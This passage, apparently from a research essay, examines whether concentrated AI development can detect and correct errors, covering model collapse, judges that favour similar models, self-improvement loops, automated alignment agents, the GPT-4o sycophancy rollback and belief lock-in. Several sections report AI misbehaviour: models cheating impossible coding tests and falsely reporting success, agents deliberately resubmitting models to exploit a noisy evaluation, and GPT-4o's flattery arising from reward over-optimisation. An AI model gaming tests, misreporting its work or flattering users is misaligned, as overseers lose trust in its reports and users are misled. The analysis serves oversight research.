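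Averaging over all the rounds so far makes several models overtake a single model later than they do in the round-by-round results. Suppose one model starts with a perplexity of 30, which rises by 3 each round, and a group of four starts at 36 and rises by 1. The group has lower perplexity from the fifth round, but its average is lower only from the eighth.

The advantage seems to come from differences between the models rather than from their number. Two copies trained on the same full dataset did not avoid the decline, but OPT did better when paired with GPT-2 than with another OPT, and GPT-2 also did better when paired with OPT. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own output, which mostly repeats what it already represents, but can learn from a model that has retained different information. A fresh copy of OPT did about equally well whether it trained on the single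 model's output or the sixteen models' output. This supports their explanation, since the sixteen models' text was apparently more useful to the models that exchanged it without being better in itself.

Another possible explanation is that each of the sixteen models trains on only a sixteenth of the text and so has less chance to go wrong. Hodel and West tested this by training single models on their own output with different amounts of text. The results were similar, so the amount of data cannot explain the whole effect.

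Larger models benefited more from diversity. The best number of models over ten rounds rose from four with the smaller models to sixteen, the most tested, with versions of OPT and GPT-2 of about 350 million parameters. A larger model on its own started out better than a smaller one but deteriorated more. Using more text had a less consistent effect, and with GPT-2 it lowered the best number of models.

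Like Shumailov and colleagues, Hodel and West generated text in their main experiment with beam search, which discards rare wording. Several models trained on different text might partly make up for this, because they would favour different wording. But the best number of models changed little when Hodel and West made the output more random, or when they replaced 10% of the generated text with real text in each round. Adding real text did help the single model most, which narrowed the gap between it and the groups of models.

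These experiments differ greatly from the training of commercial models. The largest model had 355 million parameters, while Hodel and West estimate that the leading models have trillions. The copies began with identical weights and learned from random portions of one small collection, so they differed far less than models built for different purposes could. Developers would filter the generated text, but nobody did so here. The only measure was perplexity, an average over ordinary Wikipedia text, which cannot show whether rare facts survived. Small models take little compute to retrain, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with filtering and a separate test of rare facts.

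Even if the result holds for large models, it doesn't show that the number of companies matters. One company could train sixteen models on separate parts of its data and then on one another's output. Sixteen companies that all trained on the same public web would be closer to the two copies that shared a dataset and declined anyway. A new developer would add more if it brought data that the others lack, such as local archives or recordings of a dialect.

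In Wu and colleagues' theory, a group of models that learn only from one another eventually collapses, however large it is, so adding more models only slows the loss. Several models would be most useful where real data is scarce, because they would give people more time to collect it.

Few developers would choose to divide their data for this reason. In the main experiment, the single model performed better for the first few rounds, and a round for a commercial model could take a year or more. A company that trained on a quarter of the available text would fall behind its competitors long before it saw any benefit. Hodel and West therefore suggest public subsidies for specialised models that use less common data or serve minority communities.

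## Whether concentrated AI can notice and correct its errors

A developer whose model has lost rare knowledge can restore it by training on better text, but only after discovering the loss. Correcting an error requires somebody independent enough to notice it, a way to get it fixed, and an alternative for people to use in the meantime. Developers increasingly rely on other models to spot wrong answers, which are harder to notice than outages.

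### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether a model is a fair judge of models that resemble it. They first needed a measure of resemblance. On a multiple-choice question, each model gives every option a probability. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the figure for two independent models that are right as often as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is then

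$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose there are four options and each model gives the right one an average probability of 0.7. The expected agreement is $0.7^2+0.3^2/3=0.52$. If the observed agreement is 0.64, the similarity is $0.12/0.48=0.25$. Independent models would score zero. An earlier measure, error consistency, counted any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that always gave different wrong answers would have looked identical.

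Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark, without an answer key, the free-text answers that 39 models gave to questions from a hard general test. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. Kim and colleagues found similarly inflated marks on multiple-choice questions.

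A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge therefore ranked the two in the wrong order, and probably marked many wrong answers from both as correct.

A judge from another company can catch a model's errors only if it doesn't fail on the same questions, and such judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. However, their calculation of expected agreement treats all questions as equally hard, which is the weakness that Jo and colleagues found in such baselines.

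### Models that check their own work

A model is the least independent judge of its own answers. In experiments from around 2023, models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside help often failed to improve it, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can still misreport their own work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' results on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

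Outside feedback helps most when it is exact, like a Lean check of a mathematical proof, but most feedback is noisier. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a system that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, tests them on a fresh set of problems, and adopts the best one if it seems to beat the current version.

Suppose every proposed change lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and each measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. About 31% of the changes will then look like improvements. If the system tries ten changes per round and their errors are independent, at least one will look like an improvement in 97.5% of rounds. If the system adopts one such change whenever it finds one, it loses nearly a point of accuracy per round on average, while recording a gain each time. Using 25 times as many test problems would cut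 the standard deviation to 0.4 points, and the system would then adopt a harmful change in about 6% of rounds.

Developers often reuse the same problems for every comparison instead. A version that got a lucky score then keeps its advantage, so the system may change less often but retain a version selected partly by luck.

Seeing its own earlier attempts can also make a model perform worse. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) describes tests of two systems that prompt a model to improve on its best previous algorithms and give it feedback on them. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, both systems did worse than the same model answering afresh, and neither improved as it went on. The paper suggests that when a task needs specialised knowledge, the old attempts make the model less likely to find the best solution. Larger models may be less prone to this.

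### Repairing failures that have a test

AI agents can already do much of the work of fixing a failure when researchers can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, unsupported claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The researchers kept one more test hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was general.

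For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untreated model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates it.

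The agents did not need diverse ideas to make progress. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Across the ten failures, the variety of ideas declined slightly while scores rose, and starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help. Variety in the tests did matter, because agents that optimised for a single test did not improve the model generally. A single company could therefore repair known faults with many copies of one model, provided it measured each fault in several ways.

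Concentrated AI would also have to monitor its copies for cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, and could do so only by writing training data. After its best attempt, which used about 2,400 examples, the early Opus model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Both models came from the same company, so a developer can use one of its models to correct another when it has a good measure of what is wrong.

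### Failures nobody has thought to measure

An agent cannot optimise for a test that does not exist, so somebody has to judge which problems deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed clear and confident preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with these researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little.

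The researchers' preferences may also be wrong. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. After discussion, it was 68% for preferences they held strongly. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, an error that a second reader can easily correct.

Models also tend to approve too much. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models reviewed proposals for machine-learning research and, on average, passed about 65% of those that experts considered unsound. Telling them to be stricter raised the share of unsound proposals they caught from 35% to 85%. But a combined score that also counts mistakes about sound proposals rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, which suggests the stricter models rejected many sound proposals.

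Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors will be harder to find in research done by AI than in research done by people. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data will also make related mistakes, so a large body of evidence may be weaker than it looks. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and a false assumption would make all ten wrong, the chance is at least one in twenty.

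Science usually recovers from mistakes like this because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up this idea because of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction may not be possible with very powerful AI, because a developer who wrongly believes a model is safe might discover the error only after releasing it.

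People outside a company can provide some of the independence that its own models lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Bowkis and colleagues work, has tested three Anthropic models for signs that they would sabotage AI research. According to AISI, one was a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Testing before release gives the developer time to act on the results, but the developer has to grant access.

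### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a developer can receive a warning and still release a faulty model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The result was reward over-optimisation in a commercial product: the new model praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

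Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines said the model should not flatter people, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release an update measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of its good scores, despite the testers' unease.

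The testers were independent enough to notice something, but their warning did not lead to a change. Asking many more users for ratings might not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery rate it highly, and a larger sample would mostly have measured the same bias more precisely.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users and growing concern among AI experts and former executives.

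ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One decision by OpenAI exposed a large part of them to the fault within two days, and another removed it within a week. OpenAI could go back to the previous version, so even a company with only one model can have a replacement ready if it keeps its old versions. Going back would not have fixed a fault that both versions shared.

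OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. The software developer Simon Willison had found the company's first explanation thin, but compared the second to a good report on an outage (Willison 2025). The correction was quick because users could see the flattery in their own conversations, just as they can see when a website is down. If the update had made the model slightly too confident about one drug, few users would have had reason to complain.

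### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model ran on computers it controlled. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody could have done the same with an open-source model, because its users hold their own copies. If they replaced 5% of the remaining faulty copies each week, about half would still be in use after three months. Anyone who had adapted the faulty model would also have to adapt the replacement.

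Companies that run open-weight models for others make correction easier, because they can install the corrected version for all their customers at once. But they cannot update the copies that people run themselves, and some of those people may not want the correction. For example, someone who uses a model for fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

On the other hand, a developer cannot force a bad update on people who hold their own copies of a model. These users can see how a new version works for others before switching, and keep the old one if they prefer it. They can also repair a model themselves. Chen and colleagues improved small models from five different developers, which they could retrain only because the weights were public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o this way, even if they understood the problem.

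With open weights, therefore, many people can correct a model, but no one can correct every copy. This works well when users disagree about what needs correcting, such as how formal or cautious a model should be. Central control is better for faults that endanger other people, as long as whoever has that control recognises the danger.

### When an AI learns from the people it has taught

People can correct an AI only if some of their knowledge comes from elsewhere. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could prevent such correction. People pick up beliefs from an AI, developers train the AI on what people write and prefer, and the AI repeats those beliefs to people as if they were new evidence. Everyone grows more confident without learning anything. The paper calls it lock-in when a belief becomes dominant and contrary evidence no longer shifts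 it.

In their model, one AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate a fixed quantity. In each round, every person takes a new measurement with some random error and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI pools everyone's estimates and reports back. The AI discounts each person's stated confidence by a factor $\lambda_1$, and people discount the AI's by $\lambda_2$, where a factor of 1 means taking it at face value. One unit of confidence in the AI's estimate therefore adds $\lambda_2$ units to each person's, and together they return $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units to the AI. The group locks in a wrong value if

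$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 people and both factors at 0.11, the left side is 1.21, so after 20 trips from the AI to the people and back, one early piece of evidence counts as much as 45 pieces. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the recycled evidence soon outweighs them. Below the threshold, recycled evidence counts for less after every trip, and the group finds the truth.

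"Wrong" here covers any value that is not exactly right, so the result is less alarming than it may sound. If 100 people's errors are independent, the average of their first measurements will typically be a tenth as far off as one person's measurement. The bigger problem is that the group becomes too sure of its estimate to improve it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give individual opinions less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and the AI's own independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

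The same formula can show when more AIs would help. With 100 people and both factors at 0.2, the left side is 4, so a single AI leads to lock-in. If ten AIs each serve ten people and learn only from them, the left side falls to 0.4 for each group, and every group reaches the truth. But if each AI learns from all 100 people, the figure for the whole system is 4 again, so dividing users among several AIs does not prevent lock-in if every developer trains on the same data.

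Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions on a political or social question and repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, which summarised their opinions back to them. On all four questions, the copies converged near one extreme. People might well behave differently, since every participant was the same small model and had instructions about how far to trust the authority. No new evidence entered the discussion, so the simulation could not test whether evidence would have changed the outcome.

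They looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They arranged the concepts in people's messages in a tree and measured variety by the distance between two random concepts. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new model version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

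That happened for concepts about morality, politics and religion at all three version changes they could examine. Over the whole year, however, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

The researchers call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. People might, for example, have used a new version more often for certain tasks because it was better at them. The data also cannot show whether OpenAI had trained the new versions on beliefs that people got from the old ones, and lock-in depends on that step. A company with its own chatbot could test this more directly by giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions and tracking what they write.

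### Whether different AIs would correct one another

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose a varied population of AIs with no central controller, so its members would have to influence one another. In their preprint, they test whether models can do this by having them debate contested questions, such as whether to ban factory farming. A human expert tried to provoke the commercial models into extreme positions. In separate debates among open models, two of the models did the provoking.

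Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues scored how stable each model's comments were in meaning, tone and complexity, and counted a change of opinion when the score fell below a threshold. The open models changed their opinions more often than the commercial models, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters of meaning at the peak, compared with five for the commercial models. The researchers conclude that open models make a population more resilient.

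The comparison is uneven because the open models faced two provoking models, while the commercial ones faced a single person. The researchers acknowledge that this probably contributed to the difference. More importantly, the questions have no agreed answers, so the debates could not show whether any errors were corrected. A model that is easily persuaded to drop a bad position may also be just as easily persuaded to adopt one. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often sided with the provokers, one of which argued for AI-run government to protect nature.

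King's College London reports that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct. But the preprint's debates tested only whether provocation could push models off course, not whether other models could then correct them.

Influence between models corrects errors only if they switch answers more often when they are wrong. Suppose two models disagree on 100 questions, and the first is right on 60 of them and the second on the other 40. If the first switches to the second's answer half the time, whether or not its own was right, it ends up right on 50. If it switches on 70% of the questions it had wrong and 20% of those it had right, it ends up right on 76.

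A training experiment by Goel and colleagues provides better evidence that this can happen. They used a small model specially trained for a task to label examples, then trained a larger model on those labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the small models had an average accuracy of 79.2%. The larger models' average rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after it, so they had learned from the small models without copying all their mistakes.

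To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the correct answers. On questions that the small teacher got right but the models trained on correct answers still got wrong, the teacher-trained models were right 42% of the time. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the models trained on correct answers got right, the teacher-trained models were right 72% of the time, so the teacher's mistakes misled them in at most 28% of cases. The larger models also gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. After allowing for differences in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained significant.

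This supports the idea that different models can correct one another, but as in Hodel and West's experiments, the differences need not come from having several companies. Models from separate developers may also be too alike to correct one another. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suspect that shared biases in training data explain some of the similarities between the commercial models in the debates they ran.

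Users can also switch to a rival model until a faulty one is fixed, but the rival may have the same fault. Someone who left ChatGPT because of its flattery could have tried another chatbot, but that chatbot's developer might also have trained it on ratings from people who liked flattery.

A fairer test of the proposal would give groups of models questions with known answers, start one model in each group with a wrong answer, and count how often the others correct the error and how often they adopt it. Comparing groups of copies, groups from different developers and groups trained on different data would show which kind of variety helps correct errors.
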